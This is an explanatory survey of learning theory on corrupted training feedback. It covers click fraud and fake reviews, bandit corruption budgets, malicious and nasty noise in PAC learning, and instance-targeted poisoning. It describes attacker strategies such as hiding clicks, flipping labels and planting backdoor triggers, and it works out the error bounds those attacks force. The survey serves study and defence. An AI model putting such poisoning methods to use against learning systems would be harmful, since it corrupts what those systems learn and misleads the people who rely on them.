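# Corrupted training feedback in theory: data poisoning, reward corruption and environment manipulation

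## What does it mean to corrupt a learner's feedback?

Training feedback is corrupted when it changes between its source and the algorithm that learns from it. The source may be a person labelling photographs, a reader clicking on a headline or a customer rating a restaurant. *Corruption* covers any such change, whatever its cause. *Poisoning* is deliberate corruption, in which somebody alters training data or feedback to change what the algorithm learns. Learning theorists usually treat accidental and deliberate corruption together. They imagine an adversary with limited powers, work out the worst it could do, and look for algorithms that keep the damage small. A guarantee against this adversary also covers accidents of the same size, so the theorems seldom depend on whether the corruption was deliberate.

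Online advertising is the usual motivating example. A platform picks an ad for each page view and learns from the clicks which ads to show more often. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that makes a rival's ad look unpopular by repeatedly running searches that bring it up and never clicking on it. Fake clicks can also make an ad placement look effective. The Media Online's *Ghost clicks, real advertising losses* (2026), a trade article whose author sells fraud detection, describes a loop in which the bidding algorithm then spends more on that placement, which attracts more fake clicks. Lunio, another vendor in this market, analysed 2.7 billion ad clicks and classed 8.51% of paid traffic as invalid, according to Advanced Television's *$63bn lost to IVT across digital advertising in 2025* (2026). That figure includes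 accidental clicks, which corrupt the feedback but don't count as poisoning.

Reviews have the same weakness. In September 2026 Singapore's competition regulator acted against a seller of fake reviews with about 100 business clients, according to The Straits Times' *Competition watchdog takes action against fake review provider, 45 businesses*. Companies can also suppress true feedback. The Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes an October 2026 suit in which the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company Digital Forensics paid people to write favourable reviews and steered unhappy customers to fake complaint sites that published nothing. Corruption can also be unintentional. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of building work next door that makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while.

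### Three kinds of learner

In supervised learning, the simplest setting, the learner receives a fixed set of n labelled examples and picks a rule that fits them. Each example is an input with a label, such as the text of a review marked "genuine" or "fake". The learner's error is the chance that its rule mislabels a new example from the uncorrupted source.

A *bandit learner* gathers its own data. In each of T rounds, it picks one of K actions (arms) and sees only that action's reward. The first example in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) is a news site that chooses an article for each visitor. *LOLA* (2024) uses the same model for choosing among headlines, treating a click as the reward and assuming each headline has a constant click rate.

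Suppose a news site has two articles. Visitors click on article A in 60% of the visits that show it and on article B in 50%. The site's operator expects a million visits but does not know these rates, and someone fakes or hides clicks.

The *clean reward* of a visit is the reward before any corruption: 1 if the visitor really clicked, 0 if not. The *gap* Δ of an action is the difference in average clean reward between the best action and that one, so B has a gap of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. *Regret* is the clean reward that the learner loses compared with always playing the best action. On average it equals the sum, over all actions, of the gap times the number of times the learner plays that action:

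Regret = Σₐ Δ(a) · N(a)

Always showing A would earn 600,000 clicks on average. Each showing of B loses a tenth of a click on average, so a site that tosses a coin for every visitor has a regret of 50,000, and a site that always shows B has a regret of 100,000. When nobody interferes, standard algorithms show B on the order of (log T)/Δ² times, which is roughly 1,400 visits up to a constant factor, and lose about 140 clicks times the same constant. Regret that grows in proportion to T (*linear regret*) means that the learner keeps making the same mistake for as long as it runs.

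Some learners must also reckon with where their actions lead. A lurid headline may win a click now and leave a visitor annoyed enough to go elsewhere. A *Markov decision process* describes such problems with a set of states (here, the visitor's mood and reading history), a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a *transition* probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. The next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its *value* is the total reward one should expect from following it, and with h steps left the value obeys a recursion:

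V_h(s) = r(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V_{h−1}(s′), with V_0 = 0

The sum runs over possible next states. For tasks without a fixed end, theorists usually multiply it by a discount factor slightly below 1. *Reinforcement learning* means learning a good policy by acting, and regret here compares the value of the learner's successive policies with that of the best policy. Under this recursion, false transitions can do a lot of harm, because a wrong record of what happens after one headline distorts the estimated value of every state from which a visitor might reach that headline.

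### Noise, corruption and evasion

Clicks are random even when nobody interferes, but this randomness averages out. After n visits, A's recorded click rate typically differs from 0.6 by about √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), or about 0.005 after 10,000 visits. Random recording errors also do fairly little harm. If one record in ten flips by chance, A's recorded rate settles at 0.58 and B's at 0.50, so the site needs more visits but still ranks the articles correctly.

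An adversary can choose which errors to introduce. If someone hides one in five of A's clicks, A's recorded rate settles at 0.48, below B's, and more data only strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking. Enough fake clicks on B would also reverse the ranking. Suppose that each fake click is recorded on a visit that would otherwise have had no click, and that all of A's records are accurate. If 8.51% of B's recorded clicks were fake, which is the average Lunio reported, B's recorded rate would be about 0.55, still below A's. At 24.2%, Lunio's figure for TikTok, it would be 0.66, above A's.

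*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates poisoning, which happens during training, from *evasion*, in which an attacker modifies an input to a model that has already been trained. A spammer who rewords a message until a fixed filter lets it through is practising evasion and leaves the filter's training data untouched. In a backdoor attack, poisoned data teach the model a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input.

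### Six choices that fix a threat model

A *threat model* is a statement of what the adversary can do and what counts as harm. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the learning method and stage, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classifies them along seven dimensions. Six choices in the threat model matter most for reading theorems, and when two results seem to conflict, the reason is often that they differ on one of these choices.

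Attacks on a learner's feedback differ in what the adversary may alter. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers the main options for a labelled sample. A label-flipping attack changes only the labels, a clean-label attack changes only the inputs, and the most general adversary replaces whole examples. Against a bandit learner, the adversary alters the reward. In a Markov decision process, it can also alter the record of the next state. If a system learns from human preferences, the adversary can falsify judgments about which of two answers is better. The news site's adversary can fake or hide a click but cannot change which article the site displayed.

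Timing matters as much as reach. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, each round has four steps:

1. The learner sets a probability for each action.
2. Every action's clean reward comes up at random.
3. The adversary, who knows those rewards and probabilities, fixes a corrupted reward for every action.
4. The learner draws its action and sees the corrupted reward for it.

A *weak adversary* chooses its corruption before the learner draws an action, while a *strong adversary* chooses afterwards. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the strong adversary sees the chosen action and the reward before it alters anything. A botnet that must schedule its clicks in advance resembles the weak kind, while malicious software in the visitor's browser, which can check which article has loaded, resembles the strong kind. The order makes a large difference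 because a learner can hide its next action from a weak adversary by randomising. Names vary between papers, and Wang and colleagues call the weak adversary "medium" and keep "weak" for one that ignores the learner's actions. Formal noise models for fixed samples similarly differ in whether the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing what to corrupt.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, with a grey range between. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes a white-box attacker who can even follow the model's parameters at each training step. This assumption suits a guarantee, because a bound on damage means more when it holds against a better-informed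 opponent. A demonstrated attack, however, is more worrying the less the attacker needs to know. The learner's knowledge also matters, since an algorithm that must know the amount of corruption in advance is much less useful than one that need not.

Theorists measure that amount in three ways. The *corruption rate* η is the fraction of examples or rounds that the adversary may corrupt. A plain count of corrupted rounds is the second measure, used for instance by *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026). Most bandit papers use a *corruption budget* C, which adds up the sizes of the changes. Write rₜ(a) for the clean reward of action a in round t and r′ₜ(a) for the corrupted one. Lykouris and colleagues take the largest change in each round and add these up over the run:

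C = Σₜ maxₐ |r′ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)|

Wang and colleagues count only the change to the action that the learner played. Hiding a click on A counts toward a weak adversary's total corruption even if the site then shows B, while for a strong adversary only changes that the learner sees count.

For clicks, the count of corrupted rounds equals the sum of the sizes of the changes in reward, because faking or hiding a click changes the reward by exactly 1. The two can differ for ratings. On a five-star scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, turning four stars into five corrupts one round but adds only 0.25 to the sum. Corrupting ratings can also cost little money. A restaurant with 50 genuine reviews averaging 4.0 needs 50 fake five-star reviews to display 4.5, and the Singapore seller gave clients a calculator for working this out. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* found listings that offered posters S$1 to S$2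 per review, so the posters' fees for all 50 would be at most S$100.

The choice between η and C can determine whether a theorem's guarantee is meaningful. A fixed C becomes a vanishing fraction of a long run, whereas a fixed η allows a budget that grows with T. Suppose the site shows A on all of a million visits and someone hides a fifth of the clicks. This takes about 120,000 alterations, so η = 0.12 and C = 120,000. A guarantee that regret will not exceed C is then useless, because even showing B to everyone would lose the site only 100,000 clicks.

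The fifth choice is the adversary's aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the learner worse in general, while a targeted attack tries to force one chosen outcome, such as a particular label for a particular input or a *target policy*, the behaviour the attacker wants the learner to adopt. These aims nearly coincide when the site has only two articles, since the only way to hurt it is to promote B. If there are ten articles, a vandal succeeds when the site shows any of the nine worse ones, but an author who wants readers needs it to show one specific article.

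### Scoring on clean or corrupted rewards

The last choice is whether to score the learner on clean or corrupted rewards, which for a website means the clicks that really happened or the clicks in its records. Lykouris and colleagues take the corrupted reward to be what the learner both sees and earns. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, argue that click fraud and fake reviews call for the clean score, since a site's operator doesn't want to maximise fake clicks. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, says the right measure depends on the application. If a learner follows expert forecasts and the forecasts themselves are corrupted, it should be scored on the corrupted losses because it actually suffers them, but if only its observations are corrupted, it should be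 scored on the clean losses.

For any one run, the two scores differ by at most 2C. To see this, compare the learner with some fixed action a, and write aₜ for the action it played in round t. Its clean regret against a is the sum of rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ), and its corrupted regret is the sum of r′ₜ(a) − r′ₜ(aₜ). Subtract the first from the second, and each round contributes

[r′ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)] − [r′ₜ(aₜ) − rₜ(aₜ)]

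Neither bracket can exceed, in absolute value, the biggest change the adversary made in that round, so the round contributes at most twice that change. These biggest changes add up to at most C over the whole run, so the total difference is at most 2C. This holds for every fixed action a, including the best one under either score. With a thousand fake clicks, the site's regret under one score differs from its regret under the other by at most 2,000.

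Switching between corrupted and clean losses therefore changes only the constants in a bound that already contains a term of order C. Finer bounds change by more than their constants. For a setting where the learner sees the losses of all actions, Ito proves a bound for corrupted losses that grows only with the square root of C, but converting it to clean losses adds a term of order C.

When C is large, a strategy can also have zero regret on the corrupted rewards and high regret on the clean ones. In an example adapted from Gupta and colleagues, someone tosses a coin on each visit and, on heads, swaps the click outcomes of A and B before any feedback reaches the site. Both articles then appear to have a click rate of 0.55, so every strategy has an average regret of zero on the corrupted rewards. The records would look the same if B were the better article, so no algorithm can tell which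 article is better, and any algorithm loses an average of at least 50,000 real clicks in at least one of the two cases. From here on, "regret" means clean regret unless stated otherwise.

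## How much error does a corrupted training set force?

When the training set is fixed, the adversary acts once, before learning starts, and theorists measure the damage by the learner's error on new, clean examples. They compare that error with what a learner can achieve on clean data. They usually define success as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner knows that the true rule, called the *target*, belongs to a given class of candidate rules. Inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and the target labels them. For any chosen ε and δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new inputs from D. Because this error is an average over inputs, an attacker may still be able to spoil the prediction at one chosen input even when the error is small.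 *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) treats that problem separately.

The number of examples this takes depends on how flexible the class is. Its *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule for spotting fake reviews flags every review of at most t words. Any single review can be given either label by choosing t, but no t flags the longer of two reviews and passes the shorter, so the VC dimension is 1. The class of rules that compare a weighted sum of k features with a cut-off has VC dimension k + 1. With clean data, a class of VC dimension d needs on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and a class of infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable.

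### From random mislabelling to nasty noise

In the mildest standard model, *random label noise*, each label flips independently with probability η < 1/2. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced it. Suppose a rule has true error e. It disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label survived, or if the rule is right and the label flipped, so its rate of disagreement with the data is

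(1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e

At η = 0.1, the target disagrees with 10% of the recorded labels and a rule with 5% true error disagrees with 14%. As with randomly misrecorded clicks, the better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, so with enough data the learner can get arbitrarily close to the target, even if η is near one half. Kearns (1998) showed in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* that many fast algorithms also tolerate this noise, namely those that use the data only to estimate averages.

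In *Huber contamination*, each example comes from the clean source with probability 1 − η and otherwise from an outlier distribution. An adversary picks this distribution before any data arrive and can include any inputs with any labels. Random label noise is the special case in which the outliers are ordinary inputs with the wrong label. Theorists apply the same mixture to corrupted rewards.

*Malicious noise*, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, lets the adversary react during training. Each example independently has probability η of being one the adversary may replace with any input and label. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) gave this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the target, the distribution and the learner's internal state. The adversary still cannot foresee later examples or choose which examples it gets to replace.

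The *nasty noise* model, from *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), removes both of these limits. The adversary sees the whole clean sample of n examples, chooses which to alter and replaces those with anything it likes. The number of altered examples must follow the binomial distribution with parameters n and η, as under malicious noise, so it averages ηn. Because the adversary chooses which examples to alter, it can delete the most informative ones, whereas a malicious adversary can in effect only add bad examples to a fair, slightly smaller clean sample.

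### Two rules that fit equally well

Under either of the two strongest models, the learner cannot avoid some error, however much data it has. The proof takes two candidate rules and shows that the adversary can make the data look the same whichever one is true.

Return to the rules about review length. Rule A flags reviews of ten words or fewer as fake, and rule B flags those of nine or fewer, so they disagree only about reviews of exactly ten words. Let p be the share of such reviews in the clean source, and suppose that A is true. Under malicious noise, a fraction (1 − η)p of the training set consists of clean ten-word reviews with the label "fake". The adversary makes every example it controls a ten-word review with the label "genuine", which adds a fraction η. The two piles are equal when

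(1 − η)p = η, or p = η/(1 − η)

If B is true, the adversary does the same with the labels swapped, and the learner receives data from the same distribution. At η = 0.1, p is 1/9, or about 0.11. Out of 1,000 examples, about 900 are clean, and about 100 of these are ten-word reviews with the true label. The adversary's 100 examples have the opposite label. Whether the learner calls ten-word reviews fake or genuine, it is wrong about all of them in one of the two cases, which is an error of 11%.

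Kearns and Li proved this floor for every class containing two rules that, across some four inputs, produce all four possible pairs of labels. Almost any interesting class meets this condition. They express the floor as a limit on the noise rate, showing that a learner can reach error ε only if the rate of malicious noise is below ε/(1 + ε). An error of 10% therefore requires a corruption rate under about 9.1%.

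A nasty adversary can do the same with a larger group of reviews. Suppose ten-word reviews make up a share 2η of the source. For each one in the sample, the adversary tosses a fair coin and flips the label on heads. The number of ten-word reviews is binomial with parameters n and 2η, so the number of flips is binomial with parameters n and η, as the model requires. At η = 0.1, about 200 of 1,000 examples are ten-word reviews, and after about 100 flips half of them are labeled "fake" and half "genuine". The learner's error is then 20% in one of the two cases. A malicious adversary could not create a tie in a group this large, because about 180 true labels would remain, against its 100 false ones. The nasty adversary can, because each change removes a true label and adds a false one. This attack changes only labels, so the floor of 2η also applies to the label-flipping attacks described earlier.

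Getting close to the lowest achievable error also takes a lot of data. *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) proved that when the malicious noise rate η is Δ below the limit ε/(1 + ε), learning to a target error ε takes on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. With η = 0.1 and d = 10, the formula gives about 200 examples for a target error of 0.20 and about 3,800 for 0.12.

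### What a coin toss buys

These floors assume that the learner's final rule always gives the same answer for the same input. A randomised rule can toss a coin for each ten-word review, so it gets about half of them wrong whether A or B is true. Under malicious noise, this halves the error to ½·η/(1 − η), about 5.6% at η = 0.1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no rule can do better, but with a reasonable amount of data their method lowered the error only to 6/7 of the floor for fixed rules, or 9.5%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gave a method that gets within any chosen distance of the optimum, using a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

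Blanc's algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of candidate rules and uses it to assign a probability to each label for each input. In each round, it searches for the candidate that would make these predictions worst if it were the target, and shifts some weight towards that candidate. When no candidate would make the predictions bad, their error is near the optimum whichever candidate is the target.

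Nasty noise is harder to hedge against. For the example with ten-word reviews, a coin toss would cut the error from 2η to η, but Blanc found a better attack that forces 3η/2 when the learner does not know D. Suppose the class can label some large set of reviews in every possible way, and take η = 0.1. One known review makes up about 10% of the clean data. A second review, whose identity is secret, makes up another 10%, and the rest of the data are spread thinly over the other reviews. The adversary does two things:

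- It removes nearly all copies of the secret review and leaves a trickle with the wrong label, so that this review looks like any of the rare ones.
- It turns the removed examples into copies of the known review with the wrong label, so that the labels of the known review split evenly.

The learner can do no better than guess at random on the known review, which adds 5% to its error. It also learns the wrong label for the secret review, because nothing distinguishes that review from the many rare reviews with correct labels. This adds another 10%, for a total error of 15%.

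A learner that knew D would notice if a review that should make up a tenth of the sample was almost missing. Blanc proves that such a learner can reduce its error to about η, and that a large enough clean sample of unlabelled inputs can replace full knowledge of D. Trustworthy unlabelled data are therefore somewhat useful as a defence, although nobody yet has a fast version of this learner. The table gives the lowest worst-case error that a learner can guarantee with unlimited data and computing time.

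| Noise, with η = 0.1 | Fixed rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) ≈ 0.11 | ½·η/(1 − η) ≈ 0.056 |
| Nasty, D unknown | 2η = 0.20 | 3η/2 = 0.15 |
| Nasty, D known | 2η = 0.20 | η = 0.10 |

The higher figures for fixed rules depend on inputs that recur often, like the ten-word reviews. If rules A and B disagreed on many rare inputs, a fixed rule could follow A on half of them and B on the other half, and would be wrong on only half of them whichever rule was correct. Blanc shows that, in general, when no single input has a high probability, the learner can make all its random choices in advance and get a fixed rule about as accurate as the randomised one. The right-hand column is probably the better guide for data such as full review texts, which seldom repeat word for word.

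### Why brute force is enough

A learner with unlimited computing time can match the lower bounds on error for fixed rules by trying every rule in the class and keeping the one that disagrees with the fewest training examples.

Under malicious noise, the target disagrees only with examples that the adversary supplied, which number about ηn. The rule with the fewest disagreements therefore disagrees with at most about ηn examples, so it mislabels at most a fraction of about η/(1 − η) of the roughly (1 − η)n clean ones. The clean examples are a fair sample from D, so if the VC dimension is finite and the sample is large, every rule's error on them is close to its true error. The chosen rule's true error is therefore at most about η/(1 − η), which matches the lower bound.

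Under nasty noise, the surviving clean examples are not a fair sample, because the adversary chose which ones to remove. The argument therefore bounds the winning rule's error on the original sample, which was fair. The rule disagrees with at most ηn of the examples the learner received. It could also be wrong about every example the adversary altered, which adds at most about ηn more errors. Its error on the original sample is then at most about 2η, which again matches the lower bound.

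The search doesn't need to find the best rule. Kearns and Li showed for finite classes that if η is below ε/4, any rule that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of a large enough sample has true error below ε. If computing time is unlimited, every class that is PAC learnable on clean data can therefore be learned to error of order η under both models. The lowest error a learner can guarantee under nasty noise is at most twice the figure for malicious noise if the final rule is fixed, and at most three times if it is randomised. Larger differences can appear only when computing time is limited.

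### Does it help the adversary to see the sample?

Unlike a malicious adversary, a nasty one can delete clean examples and sees the entire sample before it acts. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Gregory Valiant (2024) isolate the value of seeing the sample by comparing *adaptive* adversaries, which see it first, with *oblivious* ones, which must choose their corruption before the data is drawn. The oblivious counterpart of a nasty adversary can move up to a fraction η of the clean distribution's probability wherever it likes, and the learner then receives independent draws from the result. This model, called *total variation noise*, lets the adversary delete clean examples but not see the sample before acting.

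Blanc and Valiant proved that any algorithm that succeeds with n examples against an oblivious adversary can be made safe against an adaptive one with a limited amount of extra data. The learner collects a larger sample of m examples, draws n of them at random and runs the algorithm on those. The adaptive adversary sees all m examples but cannot tell which ones the algorithm will use, so it cannot tailor its changes to that small subset. The subset therefore looks almost like independent draws from one altered distribution. The result covers adversaries who can only add examples, only delete them, only change labels, or replace examples.

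Blanc and Valiant's bound on m grows with n⁴ and with the square of the logarithm of the number of values that the adversary can turn an example into. An algorithm that needs 100 examples against the oblivious adversary might therefore need 100 million or more against the adaptive one, up to constants. The increase is probably smaller for many tasks, but some tasks do require more examples against an adaptive adversary. Suppose a learner must estimate how many distinct values a source produces, knowing that they are equally likely and that there are at most a million. The learner can estimate this from how often values repeat. In 10,000 draws from a million values there are about 50 repeats, and an adaptive adversary who may delete 1% of the sample can delete all of them, which makes the source look far larger than it is. An oblivious adversary can't target the repeats because it must act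 before the sample is drawn. For a source with up to M values, Blanc and Valiant show that about √M examples suffice against an oblivious adversary who deletes examples, while the learner needs about M against an adaptive one.

Blanc and Valiant infer that keeping a dataset secret from an attacker adds little robustness. This holds for a learner that can collect a polynomially larger sample, but secrecy could still help a good deal when the amount of data is fixed. The equivalence between attackers who see the dataset and those who don't can also fail when examples take infinitely many values. Blanc and Valiant cite a later construction in which a finite sample is enough against an adversary who adds examples without seeing the dataset, but no finite sample is enough against one who sees it first.

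### When the algorithm has to be fast

Trying every possible rule becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Suppose each rule flags a review when certain features are present and others are absent. With k yes/no features there are 3ᵏ such rules, since each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored. That is 3.5 billion rules for 20 features and about 10¹⁹ for 40. Theorists therefore study what an *efficient* algorithm can do, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of features.

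Kearns and Li gave a general method for learning under malicious noise. The learner takes an efficient algorithm that learns from s clean examples, runs it on many separate batches of s examples, and keeps the rule that does best on further test data. The method works as long as some batch happens to be clean, which allows a noise rate η of order (log s)/s. For s = 1,000 and η = 0.7%, about one batch in a thousand contains no corrupted example. A nasty adversary who knows how the learner will split the data can defeat the method by corrupting an example in every batch. A thousand batches hold a million examples, of which the adversary may corrupt about 7,000, and it needs to corrupt only 1,000.

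For particular classes, the amount of noise an efficient algorithm can tolerate depends heavily on what it can assume about the inputs. *Halfspaces* are rules that label an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, recounts that with no assumption about D, early efficient methods tolerated malicious noise of order ε/k for k features, so they tolerated less as the number of features grew. For a broad family of well-behaved distributions that includes the Gaussian, efficient algorithms now tolerate a rate of order ε, which is the best possible up to a constant. Shen showed that the number of examples one of these algorithms needs grows only about in proportion to k, and extended the analysis to a slightly relaxed form of nasty noise.

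Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that tolerance of malicious noise does not always carry over to nasty noise. It depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution or only for one.

If the learner must cope with every distribution, it carries over. Suppose an efficient algorithm reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η. Then an efficient algorithm reaches error of about

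ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. With η = 0.1 and the best malicious error for a fixed rule, ε = 1/9, this comes to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20, exactly the floor for nasty noise. The reason is that deleting examples amounts to changing the distribution. After the adversary deletes a fraction η of the clean data, what remains is a fair sample from some other distribution D′, with bad examples mixed in. The algorithm works for every distribution, so it reaches error ε on D′. On the deleted part it may be wrong everywhere, which adds η. This handles an oblivious adversary, and Blanc and Valiant's random subsampling extends the argument to one who sees the sample. As a by-product, the batch recipe of Kearns and Li gains a version that withstands nasty noise.

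The argument fails for the many efficient algorithms that work only on one particular distribution, such as the uniform one, because they have no guarantee on D′. Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large in this setting. For any factor r, say 100, there is a class of rules and a noise rate η such that an efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist. Most cryptography rests on the same assumption, so few researchers would doubt the result because of it.

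Each rule in the class contains a secret string of bits. The labels on one part of the inputs spell out the string, with many inputs repeating each bit. The labels on the other part come from a cryptographic function that uses a key derived from the string. Without the key, these labels are indistinguishable from coin tosses, so the learner has to recover the string to predict them.

A malicious adversary can add examples that give the wrong value for a bit, but it can't remove the clean examples that reveal the true value. The target gives a single answer, so when examples contradict each other, the learner knows that some came from the adversary. It can't tell which value is true, but it can treat the bit as missing. Because the strings belong to an error-correcting code, the learner can fill in the missing bits to get a short list of possible strings. It then tests each one on the second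 part of the data.

A nasty adversary replaces true examples with corrupted ones, so the learner sees no contradiction between them. The strings in this code are mostly zeros, so the adversary needs only a small budget to change every 1 into a 0. The learner then sees all zeros whatever the secret was, so the string tells it nothing about the secret.

Blanc and colleagues call an algorithm *ICE* ("ignores contradictory examples") if adding the same input twice, once with each label, never changes its output. Many algorithms have this property, including any that uses only averages of label times some function of the input, because with labels +1 and −1 the pair adds zero to every such average. For ICE algorithms, the gap between malicious and nasty noise is at most a factor of two, even with a fixed distribution. If an efficient ICE algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, some efficient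 algorithm tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2 with almost the same error.

The factor is two because a malicious adversary needs two additions to imitate one nasty replacement, a contradiction that cancels the true example and the false example itself. Against an ICE algorithm, a malicious adversary with twice the budget can therefore do whatever a nasty one can. Blanc and colleagues also show, again assuming one-way functions, that no conversion of this kind can do better than a factor of two in general. They designed the class with the unlimited gap for the proof, and it is an open question whether using contradictions helps a learner on any class that arises naturally.

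## Can an attacker spoil one chosen prediction?

A seller of fake reviews doesn't care how accurate a review filter is overall. It needs the filter to pass its own clients' reviews, and a bound on average error says little about that. In *instance-targeted poisoning*, the adversary chooses its corruption after learning which input the learner will face:

1. The source produces n training examples and one test example, all independent.
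2. The adversary sees all of them and replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples.
3. The learner, who does not know the test example, trains on the result and then predicts the test label.

The learner's error is the chance that its prediction is wrong after this attack. An input counts toward this error if some permitted corruption could spoil the prediction for it, even if no single corruption could spoil the predictions for all such inputs.

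Suppose a site learns which of 1,000 sellers have fake reviews. Any combination of sellers may be cheating, so the VC dimension d is 1,000. One large seller attracts about half of all reviews, and each of the others attracts 0.05%. A training set of 100,000 reviews then contains about 50 for each small seller, and at η = 0.001 the adversary can alter 100 reviews. An adversary who must act before seeing the test review can reverse the labels of about two small sellers, which spoils 0.1% of predictions. An adversary who sees the test review first can target its seller. If that seller is small, the adversary can choose the labels of all 50 of its training reviews, so the learner can't infer anything about the seller from them. About half of all test reviews concern small sellers, and in the worst case the learner can only guess at them, so its error is at least 25%.

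The earlier guarantee of an average error of about 2η, here 0.2%, still holds. It applies to each corrupted training set separately, and each set contains false labels for only a few sellers.

### When some rule fits perfectly

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is of order dη. Their lower bound uses the construction above, with d − 1 rare inputs that each have probability η/2. With ten sellers and η = 0.001, the nine small sellers together receive 0.45% of the reviews, and the attacker can force an error of about 0.22%.

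The upper bound comes from a learner that splits its data into about 7ηn parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.001, there are 700 parts of about 143 examples, and the adversary can corrupt at most 100 of them. It therefore succeeds only on inputs that at least 250 of the 700 models would have got wrong without the attack. For d = 10, a suitable algorithm trained on 143 clean examples has an expected error of at most about 7%. If the models are wrong 7% of the time on average, 250 or more of them can be wrong on at most about 20% of inputs. Smaller parts would make each model less accurate, while larger parts would mean fewer models, so the adversary could corrupt a larger share of the votes.

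The general theorem has looser constants. When dη is small, it puts the error between dη/32 and 42dη, or between 0.03% and 42% for d = 10 and η = 0.001. It therefore shows how the error scales with dη but gives only a rough idea of its size. The voting method uses no randomness, so an adversary gains nothing from knowing the complete algorithm.

### When the labels are noisy

Often no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. In this *agnostic* setting, theorists measure *excess error*, the learner's error minus that of the best rule in the class. Deterministic learners fail badly in this setting.

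Suppose half of one seller's reviews are fake and half genuine, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes them. Any fixed answer is wrong half the time. A natural learner predicts whichever label is more common in the training set. In a million reviews, the number of fakes varies around 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so changing 1,000 labels (η = 0.001) is usually enough to reverse the majority. An adversary who knows the test review's true label can make the learner wrong about 98% of the time. More data makes this worse, because the number of labels the adversary can change grows in proportion to the number of reviews, n, while the chance imbalance between the labels grows only with √n.

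Another deterministic rule would not help. Hanneke and colleagues consider the probability that the learner answers "fake" when a share p of the clean labels is "fake". Any sensible learner answers "genuine" at p = 0 and "fake" at p = 1, and the probability changes continuously with p, so it equals one half at some p. At that point, almost every training set is within √n changes, up to a logarithmic factor, of one that produces the opposite answer. The adversary can therefore force an error close to 1, while the best fixed answer has an error of at most one half. Hanneke and colleagues also show that a deterministic learner can keep its error below a constant multiple of the best rule's error plus a term of order dη. This bound is useful if the best rule is nearly perfect.

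They left open whether randomness would help. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that it does in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. In the example, the learner can pick 1,000 of the million reviews at random and predict the majority label among them. On average, one of the 1,000 is corrupted, and one changed label seldom changes the majority, so the adversary raises the error from 50% to about 52.5%.

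This version would fail if the adversary could see the learner's random choices in advance, since it could then alter exactly the 1,000 reviews in the sample. To prevent this, the learner can calculate the probability that a random sample would have a "fake" majority, draw one random number between 0 and 1, and answer "fake" if the number is below that probability. Suppose the probability is 0.5 on clean data and the adversary can push it to 0.475 or 0.525. An adversary that sees the number knows whether its attack will work, but its chance of success is still 52.5%. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that this conversion works for every randomised learner without increasing worst-case error. However, the source of the data must not depend on the random number, because an adversary that could choose the source after seeing the number would in effect face a deterministic learner.

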